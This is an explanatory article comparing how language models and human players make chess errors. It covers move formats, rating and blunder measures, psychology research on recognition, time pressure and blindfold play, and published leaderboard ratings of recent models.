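# How Language Models Play Chess, and What Their Errors Show About How They Think

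## What does a language model do when it plays chess?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Chess players record their games as text, so a model trained on enough of these records can continue a game by predicting the next move. A person can play against the model if a program makes each predicted move on a board. The model plays some strong moves, some absurd ones and some illegal ones.

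In January 2020 the blogger Scott Alexander published a game he had played against GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had released the year before. According to *A Very Unlikely Chess Game*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, he had asked the writer Gwern Branwen whether GPT-2 could learn chess, and Branwen's collaborator Shawn Presser had a version running within a week. Presser had trained it on more than three million games between players rated above 2000, well above the level of an ordinary club player.

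Alexander played White against GPT-2. On move 13 his knight attacked Black's queen, and GPT-2 replied Qa5, which means "queen to a5". Chess notation names each piece by a capital letter and each square by a letter for its column and a number for its row. White's queen stood on e1, at the other end of an open diagonal, so Alexander captured the black queen and lost nothing in return. Two moves later he captured a pawn on f5 with a rook, and GPT-2 took the rook with a bishop, also losing nothing in return. Alexander checkmated GPT-2 on move 26.

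A reader with the username ggreer ran the game through a chess engine, a program built to play and judge chess, and found that it was close until Black lost its queen, the strongest piece on the board. ggreer explained the losing move, queen to a5, as a habit from other games, where it often gives check because the white king starts on e1. In this game White had castled, which moves the king towards the corner, and had then put his own queen on e1. Alexander explained his own play by saying that he plays once every couple of years and was typing his moves into a board of text characters that he could barely read.

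The game contains two gross errors that look similar in the game record. A beginner might make either one out of ignorance, and a decent player might make either one in a hurry or without a clear view of the board. Do a language model's errors come from a weak player, an able player who isn't paying attention, or something unlike either?

Some of Alexander's readers did not accept that GPT-2 played chess at all. One of them, Michael Watts, compared it to a six-year-old who keeps capturing your rook with a bishop you took several turns ago. Nobody would say that child can play chess. The published moves cannot settle the question, because the software around the model removed illegal moves before they reached the board. Following a single move helps show what the model did and what the software did.

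### From text to move

Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, connected an OpenAI model to the chess site Lichess. His program first writes the opening lines of a game record, which name Garry Kasparov as White and Magnus Carlsen as Black and give their ratings as 2900 and 2800. It then adds White's first move, "1. e4", and has the model predict what comes next. The model assigns a probability to every fragment of text that could follow, and the program takes a likely one, in this case "e5", the standard reply. The program plays e5 on the board, waits for White's second move, adds both moves to the record and sends the whole text to the model again. The model keeps no board between moves, so each time it must work out whatever it needs to know about the position from the text.

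This procedure selects likely moves, whether or not they help to win. The famous names and high ratings are meant to make strong moves the likely continuation, though Carlini suspected that they made little difference. Presser also used high ratings, along with a header recording a win for the model's side. When Carlini gave the model a joke opening in which White brings out the king on move two, the model brought out its own king, one of the worst replies available. It was still a good prediction, because people who open that way are usually joking, and their opponents often joke back.

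An error can also come from the formatting of the text rather than from the chess. Game records write castling on the king's side as O-O and on the queen's side as O-O-O. After a human opponent castled with O-O, the model added "-O", which changed the opponent's move to castling on the queen's side. Carlini had left no space after the move, so the text looked unfinished. Adding the space fixed the problem.

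A program has to check that each move is legal before it reaches the board, and studies differ in how they handle illegal moves. Noever, Ciolino and Kalin (2020), in *The Chess Transformer*, trained another GPT-2 model on 2.8 million games. About a tenth of its moves were illegal, but a standard chess library filtered these out during live play, so the human opponent never saw them. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, gave their models much more help. On each turn, a model could request a picture of the board or a list of all legal moves before choosing its move. A model that requested the list could make a legal move by copying an entry from it. It lost the game if it failed three times in a row to give a valid action, or used up ten exchanges without moving. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language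 models using chess*, were stricter. They accepted one answer per position and scored an illegal move as badly as a move that allowed checkmate. Counts of illegal moves are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the study handled them.

### The move record and the position code

There are two common ways to put a chess position into text. The move record, or PGN, lists the moves from the start of the game. The position code, or FEN, describes the board at one moment and omits how the players got there. Here is the same short opening in both:

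```
Move record:    1. e4 c5 2. Nf3
Position code:  rnbqkbnr/pp1ppppp/8/2p5/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2
```

The position code lists the eight rows of the board from Black's side to White's, separated by slashes. Lowercase letters are black pieces, capitals are white ones, and digits count empty squares, so "2p5" is a row with two empty squares, a black pawn and five more empty squares. The "b" means Black is to move. The remaining fields give the castling rights, the availability of a special pawn capture (a dash here, since none is possible) and two move counters.

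The move record looks easier to a person, but following it takes more work. For example, "1. e4 c5 2. Nf3" doesn't state that the square g1 is now empty. The reader has to know that a knight started there and that this is the knight that moved. By move 40, the reader has to have applied about eighty such changes in the right order. Branwen thought this was a serious handicap for GPT-2 and proposed training on pairs of positions and moves instead. Watts objected that good players also keep the position in their heads and update it move by move. Branwen replied that in exhibitions, masters have played about 600 opponents at once when they could see the boards, but only about 50 when blindfolded. These records suggest that even masters benefit greatly from seeing the board.

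A model can play better from the full text of a game than from a position code. Carlini wanted to test his model on Lichess's chess puzzles, which come as position codes, but the model played well only from complete game text, so he had to find the full game behind each puzzle. A model does best with the format it has seen most. When two experiments give different results for how well a model plays, the format is one of the first things to compare.

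### Three kinds of player, and the engine

Arguments about "language models" and chess tend to run together three sorts of system.

General language models learn from an enormous mixture of text, only a small part of which is chess. Some are completion models, which continue a given text, as Carlini's did. Others are chat models, which are trained further on conversation. Companies usually don't disclose how much chess the training text contains, but according to an OpenAI paper quoted by Willison (2024), GPT-4's included move records only from games whose players were rated 1800 or higher.

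Reasoning models are general models with extra training in writing out a line of thought before they answer. Users can often control how much these models write through a setting called reasoning effort. Pleiss and colleagues found that GPT-5 at moderate effort wrote an average of 3,426 tokens, or about ten pages of text, for one move in a well-known opening position. Kolasani and colleagues tested models against an opponent that picked its moves at random. The reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, compared with 0.7% for the other models.

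Chess-only transformers are the same type of network as language models, but they learn from chess data alone, so they cannot hold a conversation. They appeal to researchers because their training data is known exactly, whereas researchers can only guess whether a commercial model's training text included a given position. The GPT-2 model that Noever and colleagues used falls between general language models and chess-only transformers, since it learned from 40 gigabytes of web text before it was trained on chess games.

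A finding about one of the three does not necessarily apply to the others. If a small network trained only on chess keeps an internal picture of the board, that shows what this type of network can learn from game records. A chat model, for which chess was only a small part of the training data, may have learned something much patchier.

A chess engine such as Stockfish works differently from all of them. It stores the board explicitly, and its programmers wrote the rules in. It generates every legal move from the current position, then every legal reply, then every answer to each reply, and so on until time runs out. (Real engines skip most of the unpromising branches.) It scores the positions at the ends of these lines and works backwards, assuming that it will choose the best score for itself on its own turns and that the opponent will choose the worst. An engine considering Qa5 in Alexander's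 game would have found the reply Qxa5 at the second step and rejected the move. Newer engines such as Leela Chess Zero use a neural network to judge positions and decide which lines to search, but they still search. Because an engine chooses from a list of legal moves, it does not make illegal ones. Leela made none in the 1,500 positions that Pleiss and colleagues gave it.

### How to measure play

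The usual number for playing strength is the Elo rating, after the physicist Arpad Elo. If player A has the rating Ra and player B the rating Rb, then A's expected score in a game between them, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. An advantage of 200 points raises this to 0.76, and one of 400 points raises it to 0.91. Kenneth Regan's course notes, *CSE702, Spring 2024* (University at Buffalo, 2024), trace the 400 in the formula to Elo's wish that a 200-point advantage, already the width of a class in American chess, should give a score of 75%. That score requires odds of exactly 3 to 1. Elo accepted the formula's slightly higher odds of √10 to 1, or about 3.16.

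The formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings. Adding 500 points to the rating of every player in a club would not change any prediction for games between them, so a rating has meaning only within the pool of players who earned it. Lichess' *Frequently Asked Questions* warns users against comparing their ratings with those of other organisations for this reason. Similarly, a model rated 1500 from games against engines is not necessarily as strong as a person rated 1500 on a website. Differences between pools are one reason published ratings for language models disagree.

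Ratings are calculated from whole games, so researchers use centipawn loss to judge single moves. An engine evaluates the position before and after the move, in hundredths of a pawn and from the mover's side, and the loss is the first evaluation minus the second. A move that takes a position from +50 to −250 loses 300 centipawns, while the engine's own choice has a loss of zero. Pleiss and colleagues cap the loss at 1,000 and also assign 1,000 to every illegal move, so their averages combine bad legal moves with illegal ones unless one separates the two.

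A blunder is a legal move that throws away much of the position's value, and here a fixed number of centipawns serves poorly. As Lichess points out, 300 centipawns is a disaster in a level game and almost irrelevant in one that is already won or lost. The site therefore converts the engine's evaluation, c, into a percentage chance of winning:

Win% = 100/(1 + e^(−0.00368c))

By this formula, losing 300 centipawns from a level position cuts the chance of winning from 50% to about 25%, while losing 300 from +900 cuts it only from 96% to 90%. A queen is usually counted as worth nine pawns, so losing one for nothing in a level position cuts the chance of winning from 50% to under 4%.

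The line between a blunder and a lesser mistake is a convention. Kolasani and colleagues use Lichess's cutoff, a drop of at least 30 percentage points in win probability, so the 300-centipawn slip from a level position falls just short of a blunder. In *How are moves classified*, Chess.com sets the cutoff at a loss of 0.20 expected points, and it estimates expected points partly from the player's rating. Blunder rates from different sources therefore can't be compared unless someone recomputes them using the same definition.

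An illegal move is one that the rules do not allow in the position, such as moving a piece that is no longer there or leaving one's king in check. Counts of illegal moves often also include answers that are not readable chess moves, as the count by Pleiss and colleagues does. These made up 14.4% of the answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and less than 1% of those from every other model they tested. An unreadable answer is weak evidence that a model has lost track of the pieces.

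### Board tracking, recognition and look-ahead

Choosing a chess move involves at least three abilities. Board tracking means knowing where the pieces are as the game goes on. Recognition means finding a move because the position resembles known patterns, which is how an experienced player can see a candidate move at a glance. Look-ahead means working out what a move leads to by considering the replies to it.

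GPT-2's queen move could be a failure of any of them. The network may not have accurately recorded that White had castled and put a queen on e1, so Qa5 still fitted its representation of the board. Or it may have represented the board correctly, but the resemblance to other games, where a5 is a good square for the queen, outweighed the detail that made this game different. One step of look-ahead might have caught the error in either case, but it could have done so reliably only if the network represented the board correctly, because a calculation that starts from the wrong board can miss the capture.

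Researchers can try to separate these explanations with experiments, since one bad move isn't enough to do so. They can give the model a position code, so that it doesn't have to reconstruct the board from the moves. They can also place the pieces at random, so that the position resembles nothing in the game records and the model can't rely much on recognition. Puzzles in which the natural move fails mainly test look-ahead. None of these tests fully isolates one explanation, because the model still has to read the code correctly, and a random position may simply be harder to play. The same three explanations could apply to Alexander's lost rook, even though he had a board in front of him.

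## How do human errors change with skill, time and attention?

Psychologists who study chess often scramble the pieces, shorten the thinking time, hide the board or give the player a second task, and see how the moves change. Scrambling the pieces should mainly impair recognition, hiding the board should mainly impair board tracking, and a short clock should mainly impair look-ahead. How much worse the moves get is a clue to how much the player relied on each ability.

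Most of this research is about expertise and uses blunders to measure how well people play. In *Errare humanum est*, a book chapter on chess errors, Gobet (2018) wrote that he knew of only one detailed study of the mechanisms behind them. In that study, Pertti Saariluoma gave players positions they could solve only by finding two ideas in quick succession. Most errors came at the move that linked the two ideas, and he concluded that overloaded memory explained only some of the errors.

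### What stronger players do better

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had players think aloud while they chose a move, and published the results in 1946. World-class players did not consider many more moves than weaker experts did, but they turned to the promising ones much sooner. *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* (Gobet, 2003) reports that de Groot judged that the world champion Max Euwe understood more of a position after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. De Groot's weaker players were still experts, so his finding doesn't show that novices look ahead as well as masters.

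Strong players can also rebuild a position almost perfectly after a brief look at it. To test whether strong players simply have better memories, William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973) showed players positions from real games and positions with the pieces placed at random. Recall of the real positions depended strongly on skill, but they found no effect of skill on recall of the random ones. They concluded that a master remembers familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. To someone who knows the pattern, a castled king with a rook beside it and three pawns in front is one item to remember instead of five.

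Gobet and Simon later found that masters keep a small advantage even on random boards. Smith, Bartlett and colleagues also describe experts as better than novices at recalling disrupted boards in *Are the advantages of chess expertise on visuo-spatial working-memory capacity domain specific*. A random arrangement can contain familiar pairs of pieces by chance, and a person who knows more patterns will notice more of them. If this explains the advantage, scrambling a board reduces recognition but doesn't eliminate it.

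Chase and Simon proposed that familiar patterns help players remember positions and also bring moves to mind. The player imagines one of these moves, recognises patterns in the resulting position, and uses them to think of the next move. On this theory, a master looks ahead along only a few lines, typically considering fewer than a hundred positions. The psychologist Dennis Holding disagreed, and thought that chess skill rests on look-ahead, general knowledge and the ability to judge the positions at the end of a line.

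Gobet later turned the recognition theory into a computer model. With 150,000 stored chunks, roughly the knowledge of a grandmaster (the highest title in chess), the model drew 85% of the moves it considered from stored patterns and the other 15% from rules of thumb. These percentages are predictions of the theory that nobody has measured in grandmasters. Beginners may depend on patterns as well. Astudillo-Sandoval and colleagues tested whether novices rely more on recognition or on deep look-ahead, and the answer was recognition, according to the title of PsyPost's article, *Pattern recognition drives early chess skill development*.

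Joe Doliner ran almost five million moves through a chess engine to count blunders. Slashdot's *When Chess Players Blunder* reports that he found 67,175 blunders of two pawns or more, about 13 per 1,000 moves, and that an extra 600 rating points roughly halved a player's mistakes. The engine had only two seconds per move, so the count is approximate. The rating formula gives a player with a 600-point lead an expected score of 0.97. Halving the mistakes can produce such a large advantage because a game offers dozens of chances to go wrong, and a small difference on each move adds up.

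The size of the mistakes probably changes too. *A sense of danger* (The Spectator, 2024) suggests that novices and experts err about equally often against opponents of their own strength, but that a novice allows checkmate where a grandmaster loses a pawn. The columnist admits having no hard data for this. If the theory is right, a count of two-pawn blunders would include many of the novice's mistakes but few of the grandmaster's.

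### What time pressure takes away

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, examined matches in which world champion Garry Kasparov played four to eight members of a national team at once. He had far less time for each move than in a tournament, yet his results corresponded to a rating only about 100 points below his usual one. Gobet and Simon took this as evidence that masters owe their strength mainly to recognition, since a shortage of time should weaken players much more if they rely mainly on look-ahead.

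Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, objected to calling such a loss slight, because it would have moved Kasparov from first in the world to about tenth. By the rating formula, Kasparov at his usual strength would score 64% against a player of his hurried strength. The estimate is also imprecise. After Gobet added four more matches, Kasparov's median performance rating was 2682, and the middle half of his results spanned about 200 points.

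Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) studied a larger and better controlled set of games. At the Monaco tournament, top grandmasters played each opponent once at rapid speed, with less than 30 seconds per move on average, and once blindfold at about the same speed. Chabris and Hearst compared games from six years of the tournament with classical games between the same players, played at about three minutes per move. They used an engine to find blunders, which they generally defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the engine's choice. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games and 6.85 in rapid games. Stricter definitions, up to a loss of nine pawns, gave the same pattern.

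Chabris and Hearst called the decline substantial and thought it counted against the recognition theory. Gobet drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers, because the players' blunders had risen by only 36.5% when they lost more than five-sixths of their thinking time. If their play depended mainly on look-ahead, he argued, losing that much time should have caused more blunders.

His argument assumes that the benefit of look-ahead grows in proportion to the time spent on it, which is doubtful. Suppose a player weighs three plausible moves at every turn. Looking one move ahead means considering three positions, a second move adds nine, and a third adds twenty-seven. A player with a sixth of the time therefore loses less than two moves of depth, so a modest rise in blunders is compatible with look-ahead mattering a lot. Gobet himself noted that nobody could say whether the rise was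 large without a numerical prediction to compare it with. He also pointed out that an engine set to catch gross errors misses the small inaccuracies that often decide games between grandmasters, so blunder counts may understate how much hurrying harms play.

Blitz, in which each player has about five minutes for the whole game, leaves even less time for calculation. In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Burns (2004) found that, in three samples of blitz tournaments, blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in players' ratings (a correlation of 0.9), even though players had less than 5% of the normal time. This is good evidence that whatever makes a person strong at slow chess also helps in blitz. It is weaker evidence that recognition alone is responsible, because the correlation could be just as high if everyone played much worse in blitz but finished in the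 same order.

Burns's reasoning also assumes that blitz leaves little opportunity for look-ahead. The title of a 2016 paper, *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess, and Calculation Accuracy Increases With Expertise*, contradicts that assumption. If stronger players calculate more accurately even in blitz, both theories predict a high correlation between performance in fast and slow chess.

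Van Harreveld and colleagues found that a difference in skill predicted the result of a game less well as the time limit got shorter, both in games from an online server and in world championship matches. They concluded that slow processes such as look-ahead matter at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. But fast games also contain more accidents, such as running out of time in a winning position, which would make results harder to predict even if recognition were the main source of skill.

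A more direct test is whether extra time helps only in positions that require deep calculation. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, chose two positions that had each occurred more than 12,000 times on Lichess. In the first, an engine picked the same move after shallow and deep calculation. In the second, deep calculation led it to a different move, which raised the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. The players' time limits ranged from one minute per game to fifteen minutes plus ten seconds per move.

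Players with longer time limits found better moves in the second position but not in the first, and the improvement levelled off after the shortest limits. Weaker players gained the most. Stronger players already chose good moves in one-minute games, apparently by recognising them, but they also improved with more time. Players choose their own time limits on Lichess, so the groups may differ in other ways, and two positions are a small sample.

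Both sides of the dispute accept that masters use recognition and look-ahead together. Chabris and Hearst thought the question of which one dominates "appears currently unresolvable and perhaps fruitless", while Gobet thought better experiments could answer it. The evidence so far suggests that a master's first ideas are so good because of recognition. Masters need look-ahead when their first idea is wrong, so we would expect a hurried master to play mostly sensible moves but occasionally miss a tactic.

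Gobet both lost and won games this way. In a 1984 game, when both players were short of time, the grandmaster Lubomir Ftacnik attacked Gobet's rook with a pawn and expected the rook to retreat. Gobet instead moved his queen, threatening a checkmate that Ftacnik could not stop. Attacked pieces usually move away, so the habit of expecting a retreat was reasonable, but it failed here.

### Playing without sight of the board

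Blindfold players receive the moves in notation and keep the position in their heads, so they are the closest human comparison to a language model working from a move record. In the games that Chabris and Hearst studied, grandmasters made 7.63 blunders per 1,000 moves blindfold and 6.85 in rapid games with the board in view, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010), in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, analyzed the same tournaments with a newer engine, Rybka 3, and added six later years. They counted a blunder only if it could affect the outcome. In both periods the players could look at an empty board on a screen.

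| Monaco games | Analysis | Blunders per 1,000 moves, rapid | Blunders per 1,000 moves, blindfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–1998 | Chabris and Hearst | 6.85 | 7.63 |
| 1993–1998 | Jeremic and colleagues | 7.21 | 9.02 |
| 2002–2007 | Jeremic and colleagues | 5.84 | 8.42 |

For the earlier years, Jeremic and colleagues found significantly more blunders per move in blindfold games than in rapid games, but no significant difference per game, because blindfold games were shorter. In the later years the difference was clear on both measures, mainly because rapid play had improved. The researchers suggest that grandmasters had adapted to faster tournament schedules, though the players invited to Monaco also had higher ratings by then. Hiding the board does seem to make grandmasters blunder more. The effect may be larger than the difference in these rates, because blindfold players may choose safer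 positions.

One characteristic error is failing to update the imagined board. The Soviet grandmaster Nikolai Krogius called this a "retained image". For example, a player calculates a line in which a bishop is captured, then goes on defending against that bishop. Gobet describes this as an error players make when looking ahead in ordinary chess, where they can see the current position but have to imagine future ones. Blindfold players have to imagine the current position too, which gives them more opportunities to make the error.

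Blindfold exhibitions against many opponents put more strain on memory. *After 64 Years* (Hearst, 2011) describes how Marc Lang, a German master rated around 2300, played 46 blindfold games at once over 21 hours. His screen showed only the latest move in a game. He lost two games and made very few blunders. Timur Gareyev raised the record to 48 games in 2016. *48 blindfold boards* (Silver, 2017) reports that he and his memory coach considered the first moves possibly the hardest part, because many of the games were still identical or nearly so and he risked confusing one board with another.

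These feats depend on the games making sense. Jeremic and colleagues relate that Saariluoma found in 1991 that chess masters following a blindfold game could not recall the positions when the moves were random and illegal. Skilled players therefore seem to track the board using the same store of patterns that they use for recognition. The comparison with a language model also favours the model, because it usually receives the full list of moves every turn, whereas Lang had to remember it.

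### Playing with a second task

Psychologists divide working memory, the short-term store people use while thinking, into several parts. One rehearses words, another holds images and locations, and a third directs attention. Robbins and colleagues (1996) gave chess players second tasks, each meant to occupy one of these parts. In the first experiment, players saw a position for ten seconds and then tried to rebuild it on another board, according to Hartland's *Working Memory in Chess*, a summary for students.

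Preventing the players from silently rehearsing words did not affect their recall. Pressing keys on a keypad, which occupies spatial memory, made recall worse. Producing random letters, which takes continual attention to avoid falling into a pattern, harmed it about as much.

In the second experiment, players chose moves in tactical positions. They again did not need silent rehearsal, and the keypad and random-letter tasks again hurt their performance. The random-letter task was much more disruptive than it had been for recall, so choosing a move evidently takes more controlled attention than remembering where the pieces are. In a third experiment, chess interfered more with a spatial second task than rearranging sentences did.

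In all their experiments, Robbins and colleagues found no difference between weak and strong players in how much a second task affected their play. If strong players chose moves mainly by effortless recognition, a demanding second task should have hurt them less than it hurt weak players. The experiments may have missed a real difference, but they don't support the idea that masters can play well out of habit while thinking about something else.

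Attention can also lapse without a second task. In 1956 the future world champion Tigran Petrosian had a winning position against David Bronstein, did not notice that his queen was under attack, and resigned as soon as Bronstein took it. Vladimir Kramnik, while world champion, allowed checkmate on the next move in a match against the program Deep Fritz. Gobet suggests that the effort of calculating can push an important fact, such as an attack on the queen, out of working memory. A novice could have made either mistake, but Petrosian had outplayed a leading grandmaster in the rest of the game, where a novice would have made several errors of the same size.

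### How much depends on the position

Some positions offer many ways to go wrong, so a player's blunder rate depends partly on which positions come up. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) separated the effect of the position from those of skill and time. The study used endgames with no more than six pieces on the board, counting kings and pawns. Computers have solved all of these and stored the results in tables, so blunders can be identified without relying on an engine's estimate. A move was a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. The data consisted of 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an online server and 880,000 by top tournament players.

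As a simple measure of danger, they divided the number of blunders available in a position by the number of legal moves. They called this the blunder potential, β. A player choosing at random would blunder with probability β. Real players do better, and the authors could describe them roughly by supposing that a player is c times as likely to choose any particular safe move as any particular blunder:

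blunder rate = β/(c − (c − 1)β)

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the top players. When half the legal moves are blunders, the formula gives a blunder rate of about 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the top players. When nine-tenths are blunders, the rates rise to about 38% and 8%, so a top player in a very dangerous position is more likely to blunder than an amateur in a moderately dangerous one. In the actual games, too, players rated 2700 blundered more often when nine-tenths of the legal moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did when three-tenths were.

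Anderson and colleagues then tried to predict individual blunders. They built a sample in which half the decisions were blunders, so guessing would be 50% accurate. Features of the position alone predicted blunders with 75% accuracy, the players' ratings with 55%, and the time left on the clock with 53%. Adding ratings and time to the position features did not improve accuracy. Skill mattered more when they held the position fixed. Across 25 common positions, a player's rating alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy, and the time left with 54%.

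The weak effect of time calls for caution because all the games with clock data allowed three minutes per player. The comparison is between players with a few seconds left and players with a minute or two, so nobody had time for long thought. The blunder rate rose sharply as the clock neared zero but was almost flat above about ten seconds. Relative to their blunder rate, stronger players benefited more from extra seconds, whereas Kuperwajs and colleagues found that weaker players gained more from longer games. These results needn't conflict, because the first concerns the proportion of blunders in simple endgames and the second concerns the average quality of moves in a single, more complicated position.

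Players who spent longer on a move were also more likely to blunder, even in the same position. People tend to think longer when they don't know what to do, so a long think is often a sign that the player is struggling.

In a few common endgames, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. The player to move had a forced win in these positions and could do no worse than draw, so giving up the win had no strategic purpose. Anderson and colleagues did not explain the result. Experienced players may have followed a rule that works in similar endgames but fails in these, as GPT-2 may have done when it put its queen on a5.

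Comparisons between people and language models should use the same positions for both, because a model that reaches calm positions could have a lower blunder rate than a stronger player who keeps the game complicated. The same applies to models trained to imitate human players.

### How often people play illegal moves

People sometimes play illegal moves, though writers on language models often assume that they never do. In a tournament, the players normally take back an illegal move and replace it with a legal one, so the published record leaves it out. Online boards refuse illegal moves altogether. In a Chess.com forum post, one user complains that learners come to rely on this and stop noticing illegal moves in their own calculations. *Navigating Human Language Models with Synthetic Agents* (2020), a study of GPT-2's chess, reports that a legality check of transcribed human games found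 no errors, but published games can't be used to measure how often people try to break the rules.

There is little data on how often people attempt illegal moves. According to ChessManager's *Everything about Illegal moves and Irregularities in Chess*, at least one can be expected in almost every tournament for beginners. This is an organiser's impression, and it fits a wide range of rates. In a tournament of 100 games with 30 moves by each player, one illegal move would be a rate of one in 6,000, and thirty would be a rate of one in 200.

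For blitz there are only anecdotes, such as the game Zaragatski played in a regional championship at the age of eleven, which he includes in *The 7 most illegal chess moves of all time*. He also describes how Viktor Korchnoi, then one of the two best players in the world, left the board during a game against Anatoly Karpov to ask the arbiter whether he was allowed to castle. He was, and he won the game. Korchnoi knew where every piece stood but was unsure of a rule, whereas a player who tries to move a captured knight knows the rules but has lost track of the position. A single count of illegal moves doesn't separate these two kinds of error.

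Blindfold play should be the most informative case. *Working Together* (2015) reports that Lang and Gareyev made no illegal moves when they played blindfold as a team against seven opponents. Lang's 46 record games averaged 23 moves. If the seven team games were about as long, the pair made roughly 160 moves, and a true rate of nearly 2% could still produce no illegal moves by luck. The true rate for such players is probably far lower, but seven games are too few to establish that. We also can't use them to estimate the rate for ordinary club players, most of whom would find even one blindfold game difficult.

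It is therefore reasonable to expect experienced players who can see the board to make few illegal moves, but it would be an assumption to say they make none. A fair comparison with a language model would have people play from the move record alone, without a board to look at or software that rejects illegal moves.

### Four profiles of human error

The table below shows what to expect from four kinds of player, based on these studies. The entries on blunders by hurried and blindfold masters come from counts in real games. The entries for the distracted player combine the experiments by Robbins and colleagues with individual cases, and much of the novice's row is inference. The column on illegal moves is the least certain.

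| Player | Errors to expect | Illegal moves | What should reduce the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Frequent large losses, including pieces left under attack and missed checkmates | Occasional, from ignorance of a rule or a careless look at the board; rate unknown | Learning more patterns; more time where calculation would reveal a better move |
| Hurried master | Mostly sound moves, with an occasional natural move that fails to an unexpected reply | Probably rare; only anecdotes from blitz | More time |
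| Blindfold master | Somewhat more blunders than at the same speed with the board in view; pieces imagined on squares they have left; confusion between similar games | None in seven team games; otherwise unknown | Sight of the board |
| Distracted player | Lapses that don't fit the rest of the player's game; poorer choices in tactical positions, for weak and strong players alike | Unknown | Removing the second task; a deliberate check before moving |

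## How well do language models play now, and why do the ratings disagree?

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a reasoning model that Google released in February 2026, has at least three published chess ratings. *ChessBench* (2026), a July essay credited to Anthropic's chatbot Claude, reports a rating of 1149 on the benchmark of the same name. Doroshenko reported in *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) that the model led one list on the AI Chess Leaderboard in April with 1869. Another public leaderboard, which ties its scale to Lichess ratings for slow games, gives it 2037 at medium reasoning effort. In a single rating pool, a player rated 2037 would score more than 99% of the points against one rated 1149.

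In February 2026 a GitHub user named chessllm published ratings for a pool of very small models. One with only 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) was rated 1157, eight points above Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating on ChessBench. Both ratings could be correct because they come from different pools, and the small model earned its rating against other small models.

*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) called existing chess tests for language models "ad hoc and narrow in scope". The tests differ in their opponents, how they show the position, and whether they list the legal moves. They also differ in what happens after an illegal move, which can change a rating by hundreds of points.

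### The strongest models in late 2026

The Lichess-based leaderboard rates recent models and describes its method in full. On each turn, the model receives the position code, a text diagram of the board, the move record and any reasoning it wrote earlier in the game. It does not receive a list of legal moves. After an illegal move it gets one retry, and a second illegal move loses the game.

The models play each other and several bots whose ratings never change. Two of these bots, Maia-1100 and Maia-1900, are neural networks trained to play like people at particular levels. They have played thousands of games on Lichess, so games against them connect the models' ratings to those of human players. The table shows some of the leading models and the two Maia bots. Its last column gives estimated ratings on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, based on a survey of how Lichess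 and FIDE ratings correspond.

| Player and reasoning effort | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Estimated FIDE rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 2132 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | 2040 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 2124 | 1845–2403 | 6 | 1987 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium | 2037 | 1923–2152 | 60 | 1825 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 1763 |
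| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 1652 |
| Maia-1900 | 1816 | fixed | 262 | 1560 |
| Maia-1100 | 1628 | fixed | 537 | none given |

The best models therefore seem to play about as well as good club players. Google's models lead, but the order among them is uncertain. Gemini 4 Carbon is rated 65 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort, but each rating has a margin of error of about 200 points. Many entries are based on few games because the games are expensive. One game by Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort costs nearly four dollars. The leaderboard has no entry for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's successor to GPT-6 Astra.

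A model's win record means little without its opponents' ratings. GPT-5.2 at high effort won 44 of its 62 games and has a rating of 1072, while GPT-6 Astra won only 22 of 61 and has a rating of 1996. GPT-6 Astra must have played much stronger opponents.

The leaderboard's maintainer expects the models to perform below these ratings against people, because people are better at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses. A person who noticed that a model always mishandled one type of endgame could steer later games towards it, which neither Maia nor a random mover would do on purpose.

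Puzzles measure a model's strength independently of its opponents. *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a test from the research group Epoch AI, consists of 100 positions, each with a single best move according to Stockfish. The model receives the position code and must name that move. When Epoch AI published the test in December 2025, every leading model scored below 40%. By late 2026 the best score was 83%, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. Epoch AI revised the test in October, so the two figures are not exactly comparable, but the revision changed scores only slightly.

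Epoch AI also gave five people, rated between 1700 and 2400, a sample of 20 puzzles each. The two best solved 75%, and the others solved between 40% and 50%. These puzzles were harder than the full set, since models averaged 5.4 percentage points lower on them. After adjusting for that, the best model is roughly level with the two best people. One of those two, who had a US Chess Federation rating of 2400, spent an average of only two minutes per puzzle, whereas a model could write up to a million tokens. With only 20 puzzles, that person's score could easily have been ten percentage points higher or lower.

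### What two studies found in 2025

Much of the published research on this question tested models that are now old. For LLM CHESS, Kolasani and colleagues had more than 50 models play Black against an opponent that moved at random. Each model played 30 games, and any game that reached 100 moves was a draw. The models did not see the earlier moves.

Models without reasoning training almost never won. On average, 71.9% of their games ended because the model failed to give a valid action. Most of the rest were draws. Qwen2.5-Max, for example, followed the instructions well enough to finish its games but drew 29 of 30. Only o3, an OpenAI reasoning model run at medium effort, won every game.

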